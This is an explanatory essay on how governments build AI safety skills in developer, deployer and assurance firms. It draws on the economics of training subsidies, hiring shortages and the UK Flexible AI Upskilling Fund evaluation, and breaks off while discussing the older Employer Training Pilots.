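# How governments build AI safety and foundation model expertise in firms

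## What does it mean for a firm to be capable in AI safety?

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and many smaller ones that anyone can download. Building a large one takes a lot of money, data and computing power, so a few big companies dominate that work, as the UK's AI Council noted in *The UK foundation models opportunity* (2023). Far more firms adapt existing models or use them as they are.

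A firm is capable in AI safety when it has the people, methods, equipment and working routines to find and reduce the harm its AI could do. Governments want all these firms to be good at safety as well as AI. Models can state falsehoods fluently, reproduce harmful biases and mislead users, and the staff who build or run a model are usually the first who could notice. Left alone, firms may spend too little on safety, partly because much of the harm falls on other people. Governments therefore try to raise safety capability by paying for courses, lending experts, providing computing time, testing models with the companies that make them, and writing duties into law.

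### Who has to be able to do what

A developer is a firm that trains or substantially modifies a foundation model. A deployer is a firm that uses a foundation model in its own work or products but didn't build it. An assurance provider is an outside firm that does AI assurance, which means measuring an AI system's trustworthiness and reporting the result to others. These three kinds of firm do such different safety work that a single course could hardly serve them all.

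Anthropic is a frontier laboratory, meaning that its models, which include Claude, are among the most capable in existence. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents (programs that do long tasks with little supervision), and how it divides its computing power. Measuring any of this takes staff and tools. To oversee agents, a laboratory needs a record of what they did on its systems, people who can tell from that record whether unusual behavior is harmless, and a way to intervene.

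A frontier laboratory also has to test new models for dangerous abilities and fix the problems it finds without making the product much less useful. MATS Research, which trains people for careers in AI safety, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It reports that frontier companies treat fixing these problems as a separate job. Researchers try out ideas, and production engineers then have to make them work in the product. For example, they may have to make a model give fewer harmful answers while it still follows instructions and writes code as well as before. According to MATS, nobody can study that engineering outside a frontier laboratory, and the laboratories mostly fill these jobs from their existing engineering staff.

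Suppose a firm has twenty staff, a typical size given that 97 of the 119 UK organisations that answered Gardiner & Theobald's *AI Labour Market Survey 2025* (2025) had fewer than fifty. It downloads an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone may copy, trains it further on hospital letters and sells it to clinics as a summarising tool. That makes the firm a developer. It has to find out whether its extra training weakened the refusals that the original developer put in, and how often a summary omits a drug or changes a dose. To do this, it needs a few hundred letters with known correct summaries, someone clinically qualified to mark the output, and a rule that every new version must be tested on the same letters before release.

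A furniture retailer that buys a chatbot to answer customers' questions is a deployer. It cannot see the training data or alter the model, but it can test the chatbot on awkward questions before launch, stop it from issuing refunds on its own, read a sample of conversations every week, and know who can switch it off outside working hours. This work requires a person with the time and a clear instruction to do it, but not a degree in machine learning.

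METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is an assurance provider. It has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. METR needs the same testing skill as a laboratory's own team, plus access to another company's systems and enough independence for outsiders to believe its results. It is funded by donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy, though the companies give it access to their models. Anthropic now plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to what its internal risk assessment teams have.

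### The parts of safety capability

A firm that is capable in AI safety needs people with both technical skill and what MATS's interviewees called research taste. People with research taste can choose a promising question, cut it to a manageable size and set priorities without constant guidance. MATS describes it as perhaps the hardest skill to cultivate.

Safety staff use methods such as evaluations, red-teaming and monitoring in their daily work. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. In red-teaming, people attack the model to make it misbehave. Monitoring means watching the model after release.

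Computing power and model access also limit which methods a firm can use. Running thousands of test conversations costs money, and some tests need the model's internal parameters, which the furniture retailer will not get from its supplier.

Whether a finding changes anything depends on the firm's working routines. The retailer may employ someone able to spot that the chatbot misquotes the returns policy, but if that person has nowhere to report it, the chatbot will go on misquoting it. Public schemes reach these routines least easily. A training course can improve people's skills and methods, but it does not change what they have access to or settle who signs off a release.

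### Using AI, building it and making it safe

A firm can be good at using AI or building models and still be poor at making either safe, and officials recognise the difference. In October 2025 Skills England, the UK government's skills agency, launched a framework that lists technical, responsible and non-technical skills for different jobs (*Help for UK businesses to fill £400bn AI skills gap*). The published *AI skills tools package* puts "responsible and ethical AI skills" under their own heading, separate from skills such as setting up an AI tool to handle scheduling and email.

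The support the government then offers employers is mostly about using AI. The October announcement came with a plan to give 7.5 million workers "essential AI skills" by 2030. Skills England's *New tools will help employers maximise AI productivity gains*, from June 2026, covers an apprenticeship in AI and automation, short units on AI leadership and free courses for every adult. As its title suggests, the purpose is productivity. One of its success stories is Vertis Media, a marketing firm whose co-founder Laura Cioffi says staff share tools, experiments and failures every week, and that this gave the firm the confidence to enter new markets. The firm has real skill in using AI, but a client can't learn from this how often its AI-assisted work is wrong.

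Even professionals can be skilled at using AI tools without being skilled at checking their output. MATS's interviewees reported that junior engineers often accept AI-written code uncritically and build tangled programs that someone has to rewrite, while experienced engineers spot the poor design and send it back. These are managers' unquantified impressions, but they fit the general pattern that the tool raises output immediately, while the judgement needed to assess that output comes from years of other work.

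Building models overlaps more with safety, and policy advice on it conflicts. The AI Council wanted Britain to develop national capability in foundation models, including a proving ground for testing them and stronger private firms, and warned of a technology gap that would grow harder to bridge. A University of Cambridge policy brief advised the country to lead in applying generative AI, draw on its existing strength in safe and ethical AI, and leave the race to build foundation models to others. The Cambridge advice works only if safety skills can be separated from model-building skills. They plainly can be for the furniture retailer, but this looks doubtful for the production engineering that MATS describes, since people learn that work inside the companies that build the models.

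### How short are firms of these skills?

Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) made a self-described rough estimate of safety staffing at the leading companies in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a digest of the column, puts the total at about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 staff. The total combines counts ranging from OpenAI's 200 or so to xAI's two or three, with no common definition of safety work. A company that counts the engineers who filter abusive content will appear far better staffed than one that counts only researchers. The estimate is reliable to an order of magnitude, in the hundreds of people, but probably not much more precise than that.

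Job advertisements show where companies are trying to grow. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) reviewed the leading laboratories' hiring pages in early March 2026 for the research group Epoch AI. Research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, while sales and related work made up 31% and 28%. They did not count safety posts separately, and they warn that one listing may lead to ten hires or to none. The figures therefore give some indication of commercial priorities but do not directly measure a shortage of safety staff.

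The *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) comes closer, with data on 69 open roles that its compiler took directly from the hiring systems of eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Some 46% had an explicitly senior title, and 6%, about four posts, were open to people early in their careers. Only 11 of the 69 stated a minimum number of years of experience, with a median of four. The snapshot is a small personal project that sorts jobs largely by words in the title, so it counts a chief of staff as senior along with a principal researcher. Still, its results match what MATS heard in its interviews, that many talented juniors want to enter the field but organisations cannot absorb them because too few senior people are available to supervise. MATS trains newcomers, so it had no obvious motive to find that they are not in short supply.

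Salaries are stronger evidence than opinion that people with AI safety skills are scarce. The Chinese financial news site 金融界, in *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), relayed a Business Insider interview with Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, which then had 35 staff and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. Barnes said that METR could raise the money to grow many times over but could not find enough people. An employer that cannot fill its posts at such salaries needs people with rare skills. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports the same worry about the auditors American lawmakers want to send into AI companies. One Massachusetts bill would have them evaluate models for catastrophic risk roughly every four months, but too few people have the skills to do it.

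If senior people are the bottleneck, a scheme that trains hundreds of beginners might barely reduce the shortage, at least for some years.

For ordinary firms, the evidence comes from surveys. Gardiner & Theobald, a consultancy working for the UK government, found that 35% of organisations struggled to fill AI roles and 97% saw at least one skills gap in the AI labour market. But only 119 of the 3,940 organisations it wrote to replied (3%), and firms with hiring trouble had the most reason to answer, so the 97% figure tells us little. The largest gap respondents named was in understanding AI concepts and algorithms, which has more to do with building AI than with making it safe.

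*AI Skills for Life and Work* (Fenton, Douglas and Radukic, 2026) has a much better sample of 801 private UK employers, representative across sectors and nearly all interviewed by telephone. Its data are older than the January 2026 publication date suggests, because the interviews took place between March and June 2024. At that time, 61% of employers had no staff working with AI, 28% had staff who used existing tools, 5% had staff who could apply AI models, and 5% had staff who could develop them. Only 4% had tried to recruit anyone for AI work in the previous three years. This does not contradict the 35% in Gardiner & Theobald, because their respondents were mostly companies in the AI industry.

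Fenton and colleagues also asked about checking AI output, the skill a deployer needs most. Among 348 employers with staff who work with AI, 57% rated those staff as good at judging the accuracy and reliability of AI output, 59% as good at understanding the risks, and only 45% as good at writing clear prompts. These ratings imply that staff are better at judging output than at writing prompts, which is hard to believe, and nobody tested the staff.

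While 61% of employers rated their staff as good at keeping information safe when using AI, only 19% of full-time workers in a companion survey felt confident that they could do this. Fenton and colleagues caution that the two surveys are separate studies and only loosely comparable, but 42 points is a large gap to attribute to wording. In the *AI skills for life and work general public survey findings*, 56% of people who had heard of AI called judging its accuracy an important skill, and no more than 40% felt confident in any one AI skill. These surveys rely on people rating themselves or employers rating their staff, so they don't measure whether a firm would catch a dangerous error.

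### What governments can do about it

Governments have tried six main kinds of instrument.

- Training subsidies pay for staff courses, often through match funding, a grant that covers a share of the cost on condition that the firm pays the rest.
- Specialist programmes, such as funded doctorates and fellowships, produce new experts whom firms can then hire.
- A secondment posts someone temporarily to another organisation, after which that person normally returns to the first employer and brings back what they have learned.
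- Computing and research grants give firms processor time or money for models and experiments that they could not otherwise afford.
- Joint testing and shared tools bring developers into contact with government specialists, such as those at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a body that tests advanced AI and went by the name AI Safety Institute until February 2025.
- Legal duties and professional standards require or press firms to do safety work, which gives them a reason to hire or train people who can do it.

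How much a firm benefits from any of these depends on its absorptive capacity, meaning its ability to recognise, take in and use outside knowledge. A free testing tool is little use to a company where nobody can interpret the results.

### How to tell whether a scheme added anything

To illustrate the terms economists use for this, suppose a government pays small AI firms in the north of a country £1,000 each if they send an engineer on a course in testing models. The north has 200 small AI firms and 100 of them claim the money, so the scheme costs £100,000. The south also has 200 small AI firms, but they get nothing.

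| | Firms training an engineer, year before | Firms training an engineer, year of the scheme | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| North (grant) | 40 | 100 | +60 |
| South (no grant) | 30 | 60 | +30 |

A process evaluation studies how a scheme was run and who used it. Here it would report the 100 claims, how long the form took to fill in, and how many engineers finished the course. Officials need this information, but they could not use it to work out how many of the firms would have paid for the course themselves.

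An impact evaluation estimates the scheme's effect by comparing participants with similar non-participants. One method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the south (30 firms) from the change in the north (60 firms). The remaining 30 firms are the scheme's additionality, the part of the outcome that would not have happened without it. The other 70 northern firms would have trained someone anyway, so the £70,000 they received is deadweight. Each extra firm that trained an engineer therefore cost the public about £3,300, more than three times the £1,000 grant.

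The calculation assumes that, without the grant, the north would have gained 30 firms, as the south did. But training might instead have doubled in the north, as it did in the south, in which case 80 northern firms would have trained an engineer anyway and the scheme added only 20. The table doesn't show which assumption is right. Several earlier years of data would help, because they would show whether training in the two regions used to rise and fall together.

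A randomised trial avoids the guess by choosing participants by chance. If the government draws lots among 400 applicants, pays 200 and turns 200 away, the two groups differ only by chance. If 100 of the paid firms then train an engineer and 70 of the others do, the difference of 30 directly estimates the effect, with a margin of error that narrows as the groups get bigger. This measures only training, so evaluators would have to test the firms' products to learn whether they became any safer.

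## Why might firms invest too little in these skills?

In the made-up scheme above, 70 of the 100 firms that took the grant would have trained an engineer without it. Firms pay for a good deal of training because it makes them money, so a government that wants more of it needs a reason to think firms provide too little. The oldest reason is poaching. Acemoglu and Pischke (1999), in *Beyond Becker*, trace this argument to the economist Arthur Pigou, who wrote in 1912 that firms would train too little because trained workers can leave for employers who will use their skills. Fifty years later, Gary Becker gave a reply that many labour economists came to accept.

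### Who pays for a skill that the worker can take away?

*Investment in Human Capital* (Becker, 1962) distinguishes general from specific training. General training is useful in many firms besides the one that provides it. For example, a machinist trained in the army can use the same skills at a steel or aircraft company. Specific training, such as teaching a new employee how the company is organised, raises a worker's productivity more in the firm that provides it than anywhere else. In AI safety, designing an evaluation is mostly a general skill, while knowing how one laboratory's monitoring software works is mostly specific.

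Suppose a course makes an engineer worth £5,000 a year more to every firm in the industry. If employers compete freely for staff, they will bid her pay up by the full £5,000, and her own employer must match them or lose her. It gains nothing from the course, so it won't pay. The engineer gains everything, so she will, and she can do it without savings by taking a lower wage while she learns. Becker's formula is

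W₀ = MP₀ − C

where W₀ is her wage in the training period, MP₀ is what she could have produced in that period without the training, and C is the full cost of the training, including the output lost while she studies. An engineer who could have produced £40,000 in the year, and whose training costs £10,000, earns £30,000.

If workers pay for their own training, poaching does not harm the firm that loses an engineer, because the firm did not pay for that training. Becker also rejected the usual comparison between training and research, because an employer needs a worker's consent to use their skills and the worker can charge for them, whereas a rival can copy an unpatented invention without permission.

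His cautionary example is the US military, which paid for general training and then paid trained people less than they could earn elsewhere. It easily found recruits for skilled jobs but had trouble keeping them. Well over 90% of American airline pilots had received much of their training in the armed forces. A government testing institute that trains specialists and pays them less than AI laboratories do can expect the same trouble keeping staff, although the laboratories would gain the skills.

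The employer has more to gain from specific training, since other firms won't pay the engineer extra for it. But if the employer pays the whole cost, it loses its money when she quits, and if she pays, she loses hers if the firm lays her off. Becker therefore expected them to share both the cost and the return.

### Why firms sometimes pay for general training

Many firms pay for general training, which Becker's theory rules out. Acemoglu and Pischke's main example is the German apprenticeship. Apprentices follow a set curriculum and take an external exam, so most of what they learn is useful at other firms. In a 1991 survey, the average employer spent about DM 29,600 a year on each apprentice and got back work worth about DM 11,700. The gap between these figures depends heavily on how one values the trainers' time and the apprentices' work, and on the most conservative assumptions the average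 firm made a profit. Even on those assumptions, firms with 500 or more staff lost about DM 7,600 a year on each apprentice.

Many American temporary-help agencies also teach computer and clerical skills to anyone willing, before the first assignment. Trainees are not paid for their time, but the agencies cover all the monetary costs and the trainees owe them nothing afterwards.

Acemoglu and Pischke attribute this to a "compressed wage structure", in which pay rises with skill but by less than output does. If a course raises an engineer's output by £16,000 and her pay by only £8,000, the employer keeps the other £8,000 and so has a reason to help pay for the course. Low pay alone would not give employers a reason to train, because a firm that pays everyone £5,000 less than they produce earns no more from trained staff than from untrained staff.

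Pay can lag behind output because changing jobs takes time and trouble, and because outsiders can't easily see how good an engineer is. Her general skills may also be worth most when combined with what she knows about her own firm. *The Theory of Human Capital Revisited* (2002) shows, in a model along these lines, that the chance to give specific training leads employers to invest in general training as well. There is also some direct evidence of the lag. Acemoglu and Pischke cite a finding that off-site vocational courses, which are usually very general, raise wages much less with the current employer than with later ones.

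But the same frictions bring back the poaching problem. If the engineer's next employer also pays her less than she produces, that employer profits from a course someone else paid for. *Should Firms be Required to Pay for Vocational Training?* (Stevens, 1999) uses the term "transferable skills" for skills like these, which several firms can use but which do not earn workers their full value in pay.

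### A course worth taking that the firm declines

A course in model testing might cost £10,000 and raise an engineer's output by £16,000 over the years she uses what she learned, a net gain of £6,000. But the firm expects to keep only half of the £16,000, because she may leave or win a pay rise. It would spend £10,000 to get £8,000, so it doesn't pay for the course.

Now suppose the government offers to pay 25% of the fee. The firm's cost falls to £7,500, leaving it with a net gain of £500, so it sends her. The public spends £2,500 to produce a gain of £6,000, minus the cost of raising the tax.

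Whether the subsidy was needed depends on who gets the other £8,000. If it all goes to the engineer in higher pay, Becker's reply still works: she could put £3,000 towards the fee, leaving the firm £1,000 ahead and herself £5,000 ahead without government help. This fails only if she can't afford the contribution or doesn't trust the firm to deliver the training. If the £8,000 goes to her next employer instead, neither she nor her present firm has any reason to count it, and no bargain between them will make the course worthwhile. This benefit to someone outside the bargain is called the poaching externality.

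A flat 25% subsidy will also be the wrong amount for many firms, and officials can't tell which ones. A firm that expected to keep three-quarters of the gain, or £12,000, would have paid for the course anyway, so its £2,500 subsidy is deadweight. The same subsidy is too small to persuade a firm that expected to keep 40%, or £6,400.

Economists don't know how large the poaching externality is, as Stevens acknowledges. She notes that employers' complaints about poaching in surveys cannot settle the question, because employers would also refuse to pay for general training in Becker's perfectly competitive market, where workers would pay for it instead. Her earlier paper, Stevens (1994), *A Theoretical Model of On-the-Job Training with Imperfect Competition*, finds that under-training is worst at intermediate levels of competition for workers. This makes sense because a single employer has no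 rivals to poach its workers, while with a great many employers, workers receive the full value of their skills and will pay for the training themselves.

In Moen and Rosén's model (*Does Poaching Distort Training?*, 2004), the difficulty of finding jobs and staff does not distort training if firms and employees can coordinate efficiently, for example through long-term contracts. If they can't, staff change jobs too often and get too little training, but subsidies still make matters worse because the amount of training is already the best available given that turnover. The argument that poaching justifies subsidies was also the usual defence of industrial training levies like Britain's between 1964 and 1982. It is reasonable but unproven, because it depends on what sort of contracts firms and staff can write.

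### The harm falls on other people

The points so far apply equally to accounting courses. Firms may have another reason to invest too little in safety skills, and it would remain even if no employee ever changed jobs.

Suppose the same twenty-person firm, which sells a tool for summarising hospital letters, could buy a £10,000 course that would teach its engineer to catch summaries that omit a drug. This would prevent £40,000 of expected harm. The firm would bear a fifth of that harm, £8,000, through refunds, lost contracts and compensation, and patients and clinics would bear the rest. The firm again compares £10,000 with £8,000 and declines, and it would do so even if a contract bound the engineer to it for life. The loss to society is now £30,000, compared with £6,000 in the earlier example.

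A 25% subsidy would also make the course worthwhile for the firm, but it wouldn't cover the time the engineer then needs to test every release. Each week of testing delays a sale, and the firm bears the whole cost of the delay but still only a fifth of the harm. If courts or customers made it bear more than a quarter of the harm, the course would pay for itself without public money, and the firm would also have a stronger reason to wait for the test results.

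A company cannot lose more than it owns, so a small developer could not pay for all the harm if its product injured hundreds of people. Patients may also never learn that a missing drug was the software's fault. But reputation gives firms some of the incentive that the law does not, since clinics talk to each other. The share of the harm a firm bears will vary greatly with the product, and one-fifth is only an illustration.

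Safety methods create another externality. In Becker's contrast between skills and inventions, a method for testing whether a model has dangerous abilities is more like an invention, because rivals can use it for free once a laboratory publishes it. Publication is good for everyone's safety, but the laboratory paid for the work and gets only part of the benefit, so it may do less of this research than would be worthwhile for society.

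### Firms may not know what they are missing

A clinic choosing between two summarising tools can't easily tell which one leaves fewer drugs out of its summaries. A firm that tests its tool more carefully therefore struggles to charge more for it, and has less reason to pay for testing skills.

Training is hard to observe too. As Acemoglu and Pischke explain, much of it consists of mentoring, advice and practice, which a contract can't specify precisely. A firm can promise training, pay a low wage in return, and then put the newcomer on routine work. Workers who foresee this won't accept the lower wage, so Becker's solution fails. This looks like a serious obstacle to developing research taste, the judgement about which questions to pursue, since people seem to learn it mainly by working beside someone who has it.

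Governments face the same difficulty. If officials cannot check how much training a firm gives, the firm can take a subsidy and train exactly as before. Germany deals with this by having outside bodies monitor the curriculum and certify apprentices' skills. But a certificate also lets rival employers see what a worker can do, so they bid up her pay, and the firm that trained her keeps less of the gain from training. Stevens notes that this matters most when workers can't borrow to pay for training themselves, because the firm may then be the only source of funding.

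Workers also take a risk when they specialise, because demand for a particular skill can collapse and nobody sells insurance against that. Stevens adds that fast-moving fields have a coordination problem, because workers wait to learn a skill until firms have bought the technology that requires it, while firms wait to buy the technology until they can find workers with the skill.

The deeper difficulty is that a firm needs some knowledge of a field to recognise what is useful in it. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), who coined the term in *Absorptive Capacity*, argue that a firm's absorptive capacity depends largely on what its people already know about related subjects, because people learn by linking new ideas to old ones. In one experiment they cite, students who knew one programming language, Pascal, learned another, Lisp, much more effectively than students who had never programmed, partly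 because they better understood the underlying concepts.

Cohen and Levinthal argue that learners need sustained practice on related problems to build this kind of knowledge, and that brief exposure is not enough. Hiring one expert may not be enough either. An expert can follow the research and translate it for colleagues, but the colleagues need some background of their own to use what they are told. When technology is changing fast and nobody knows where in the firm new information will matter, Cohen and Levinthal recommend exposing a fairly broad range of staff to outside knowledge. They also warn that a firm that neglects a field early on may be unable to build up a capability in it later.

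Low absorptive capacity is a reason for public help when a firm misjudges the benefit of learning. It isn't a market failure in itself, because a firm that can foresee the benefit will pay to learn. But the firms that know least are the most likely to misjudge it. The UK employers who rated their staff as good at judging AI output, though nobody had tested those staff, may well be making this mistake. Cohen and Levinthal were writing about profitable innovation, so applying their idea to safety is an analogy, but people presumably learn to read an evaluation report much as they learn other technical skills.

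### The objection: a subsidy may mostly raise pay

All these arguments assume that money can buy more skill. If specialists are scarce, it may buy the same people at a higher price.

Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, notes that spending on researchers equals the number of researchers multiplied by their average pay. If the number of researchers is fixed, extra spending can only raise their pay. A grant lets any single firm hire more researchers, but firms cannot all do so at once while that number is fixed.

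Supply is rarely fixed completely, and economists describe how far it responds with elasticities. The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which employers increase hiring when a specialist becomes 1% cheaper to employ. The elasticity of supply is the percentage by which the number of available specialists grows when pay rises by 1%. Say a subsidy covers s per cent of the original salary and pay then rises by p per cent. The cost to employers falls by s − p, so with a demand elasticity of d they want d × (s − p) per cent more people. With a supply elasticity of e, e × p per cent more people come forward. The two must match, which gives

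p ÷ s = d ÷ (d + e)

The share of the subsidy that goes to higher pay is the demand elasticity divided by the sum of the demand and supply elasticities. With a demand elasticity of 0.8 and a supply elasticity of 0.2, that share is 80%, so a 10% subsidy raises pay by 8% and hiring by only 1.6%.

The table applies this to 1,000 specialists who earn £100,000 each, with a £10,000 subsidy per post. The right-hand column shows the case where demand is the same but people enter the field far more readily.

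| | Supply elasticity 0.2 | Supply elasticity 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of subsidy going to pay | 80% | 29% |
| Rise in pay | 8% | 2.9% |
| Extra specialists hired | 16 | 57 |
| Public cost per extra specialist | £635,000 | £185,000 |

These elasticities are illustrative, but METR's trouble in finding staff even at very high salaries fits the left-hand column better than the right.

Scarcity also distorts the comparisons that evaluators use. Suppose a subsidised firm in the north hires an engineer away from a firm in the south. Difference-in-differences subtracts the south's loss of one from the north's gain of one, which gives an estimate of two extra engineers even though the total hasn't changed.

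The objection applies only partly to a training subsidy, because training increases the supply of skills, while a hiring subsidy helps firms compete for people who already have them. The objection applies more if the training depends on senior specialists, whom AI safety organisations find hardest to recruit.

### What happened to scientists' pay

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, tested the objection using American survey data on scientific staff's pay. Most research and development (R&D) spending goes on salaries, and Goolsbee found that government R&D spending raised them significantly, particularly in fields close to defence such as physics and aeronautical engineering. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, a commentary that draws on the paper, notes that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, whose work had little to do with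 defence, did not get the same rises, which makes a general boom in engineers' pay a less likely explanation.

Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of the effect of R&D policy may be 30 to 50% too high. If so, roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the estimated effect is real, whereas in Romer's extreme case there is no effect at all. More troubling for a safety scheme, Goolsbee also concluded that the subsidy reduces the research that firms without government money can afford, because they have to match the higher salaries.

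Later studies disagree about how much of the money goes into higher pay. Lokshin and Mohnen (2012), in *Do R&D tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?*, studied Dutch firms between 1997 and 2004, when a tax scheme covered part of their researchers' wages. They estimated that a 10% increase in the fraction covered raised those wages by about 2% in the short run and 2.4% in the long run. So some of the money from tax relief goes into higher pay, as it does with direct spending.

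The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019), which followed 26 industries across the rich countries of the OECD for 23 years, along with a separate sample of French firms. Governments might fund industries that are growing anyway, so the paper used changes in national defence budgets, which depend more on wars, elections and terrorist attacks than on the prospects of any one industry. A 10% increase in government-funded R&D led to 4.3% more privately funded R&D. Firms employed more research staff, and wages rose only a little.

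Moretti and colleagues say this is consistent with a fairly elastic supply of researchers, who can move in from other industries or countries. That may reconcile their result with Goolsbee's, since an industry can recruit chemists or programmers from elsewhere, but a sudden demand for aeronautical engineers is limited by how many there are. The supply of senior AI safety researchers looks more like that of aeronautical engineers. A country might still use a subsidy to attract them from abroad, which would improve its own figures without increasing the number worldwide.

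Supply eventually grows if higher pay draws people into the field, but Romer doubted that universities respond well. His assistant asked 60 leading American graduate programmes in science and engineering for information, and none provided figures on what their graduates earned. Seven of ten business schools included salaries in the application packet. Students are unlikely to respond to higher pay if they don't know about it. Romer therefore preferred schemes that train more scientists to schemes that help firms hire them.

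### Rich laboratories and everyone else

A frontier laboratory doesn't need help with course fees. It loses staff to rivals, and because only a few companies do this work, its labour market could fit Stevens's intermediate level of competition. But it also hires from those rivals and from smaller firms, and it can pay enough to keep the people it most wants. A training grant to such a company would probably go almost entirely to training it would have provided anyway. A hiring subsidy would be worse, because it would help raise salaries that METR, small developers and the government's own testing institutes would have to match.

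The safety externality, by contrast, applies fully to these laboratories. Their models reach the most people, and the worst accidents they could cause might cost more than the companies are worth. They already have money and people but lack a sufficient reason to devote them to safety, and cheaper training does not give them one.

Nearly all of these arguments apply to the firm with the hospital letters. It can't easily spare £10,000, it may lose its engineer to a richer company once she is good at testing, and most of the harm from a bad summary falls on patients. It also has few people who could follow the research on evaluations. A modest subsidy might change what the firm does, provided someone checks that the engineer learned to test and that the firm gives her time to do it.

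The furniture retailer needs skills that are cheap to teach, and if the person who reads the chatbot's conversations leaves, it can train another in days. It also bears much of the harm from a wrong answer about refunds, because customers complain. When a firm uses AI to screen job applicants, more of the harm falls on others, since people it wrongly rejects may never find out why. The retailer's main problem is that it doesn't know what mistakes its chatbot makes, and testing the chatbot with fifty awkward questions would probably help more than a grant towards a course.

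## Do subsidies and free courses lead firms to train their staff?

In April 2024 the UK government offered to pay half the price of an AI course for small firms through the Flexible AI Upskilling Fund, but the fund paid out only £381,096 of its £7.4 million. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which ran the fund, hired the research company Ipsos to evaluate it. The resulting report, *Evaluation of the Flexible AI Upskilling Fund* (2026), is unusually open about what went wrong.

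DSIT justified the Fund by the familiar problems of poaching and poor information, and by small firms' tighter training budgets.

### What the Fund offered and who took it

UK firms with 1 to 249 employees could apply if they worked in professional and business services, which includes accountants, lawyers, management consultants and advertising agencies. Each firm found its own course from a government-accredited provider. Once its staff had finished, the firm could claim back up to 50% of the cost, to a maximum of £10,000.

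DSIT expected 4,000 applications, assuming that 1% of eligible firms would apply, and planned to fund training for 4,300 employees in 2,000 firms. It received only 553, even after extending the deadline by six weeks. The sector has about 568,000 small and medium-sized firms, so roughly one in a thousand applied. DSIT approved 327 applications, of which 181 led to claims, averaging about £2,100 each. It had also set aside £150,000 for the evaluation, equal to 39% of the money paid to firms.

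About half the applicants had fewer than ten staff. Legal and accounting firms made up 20% of applicants, compared with 13% of the sector, and advertising and market research firms made up 12% of applicants, compared with 4% of the sector. Most applicants (65%) described the staff they wanted to train as novices or beginners, and 2% described them as experts.

The most common course length was between one and seven days, though 38% of successful applicants wanted something longer than four weeks. Most of the firms that Ipsos surveyed wanted training in basic AI concepts, and many of those it interviewed wanted to make better use of tools like ChatGPT. The amount of funding available may also have limited firms' ambitions. The median request was about £3,100, and one firm that considered the Fund but did not apply told Ipsos that the grant would not cover a substantial course for advanced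 users.

### Why firms found it hard to choose a course

The Fund let firms choose their training, partly because DSIT did not know what they needed and hoped to learn from what they bought. Many firms did not know either. Ipsos writes that most businesses knew which training they wanted when they applied, but only 42% of the successful applicants it surveyed already had a course in mind. Firms that understood AI better found it easier to pick a relevant course, as the idea of absorptive capacity would predict. The smallest firms found the search slow, and some had not realised that they had to find a course themselves.

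For the firms that got through, price was a smaller problem than finding suitable training. About 18% of those surveyed had struggled to find training that met their needs, while 7% had struggled to find any they could afford. When Ipsos asked why they had applied, 89% mentioned better access to AI training and only 41% mentioned extra funding. But these firms had all managed to pay their half of the fee. Some very small firms gave up because they couldn't, and others thought the form took too long for the money on offer.

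The rule about accredited providers was a check on quality, but it made the search harder. The newest courses often lacked accreditation, and in AI those may be the ones worth taking. Firms could make a case for a provider not on the official list, but some didn't understand this and dropped out.

Trade bodies solved the problem for a few firms by contacting them to offer a course of their own and pointing out that the Fund would pay half. This is convenient, but it lets the seller decide what the firm learns. Ipsos suggests a future scheme could publish a list of approved courses or help firms work out what they need.

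DSIT also got the timing wrong. It planned a short application window because it assumed that firms would need most of a year to buy and complete their training, but many wanted a course lasting a few days. After extending the window, it waited for the new deadline before assessing the early applications, and did not send some grant agreements until October. By then some courses were no longer running. Some firms had needed the training for a particular project, so they paid for it themselves or finished the project without it, and never claimed the grant.

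### The trial that DSIT had to drop

A Treasury programme for testing labour-market policies financed the Fund on the condition that DSIT run a randomised trial. The plan was to fund 2,000 of the 4,000 expected applicants and compare them with the rest. Only 553 applied, so the groups would have been too small to detect an effect, and DSIT abandoned the trial.

That leaves a process evaluation based largely on interviews and on a survey that 73 of the 327 successful firms (22%) answered. Of the firms that answered, 95% said they intended to claim their grant, but only 55% of all 327 claimed it. Respondents were evidently keener than the other firms, so the survey's other percentages are probably skewed in the same direction. A separate survey of employees, conducted through their employers, drew 105 usable responses, mostly from people who were waiting to be trained.

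Even so, there are clear signs that the Fund subsidised some training that would have happened anyway. Some 44% of the surveyed firms had already invested in AI training during the previous year, and 64% of the employees had received AI training outside the scheme. Some successful applicants said they would have gone ahead with the training without the grant, and some rejected applicants went ahead without it. Ipsos concludes that the Fund reached many firms already committed to training their staff, though it has no comparison group from which to estimate how many.

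The impact phase is still to come, and DSIT has funding for it until 2027. It will link the firms to official data on output and productivity, but this is unlikely to show clearly whether the scheme worked. Officials scored the applications, so the firms they approved probably had better plans than the ones they rejected, and a simple comparison between the two groups would overstate the scheme's effect. A few days of training for a few employees is also unlikely to change a firm's output enough to be distinguished from normal fluctuations.

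### When the government paid employers for everything

Economists have measured deadweight properly in older schemes. The closest British precedent, the Employer Training Pilots, ran in parts of England from 2002 to 2006 and was far more generous than the AI fund. Abramovsky, Battistin and colleagues (2006) studied the pilots in *Incentivising employers to train low-skilled workers*. The pilots were for employees who lacked the qualifications expected of a 16-year-old school leaver. Employers got free or subsidised courses, typically worth about £1,000 per person, and advice on what to buy. In most areas they also got money towards the employee's wages for 35 or 70 hours of study, which for a small firm could be 150% of a basic hourly rate.

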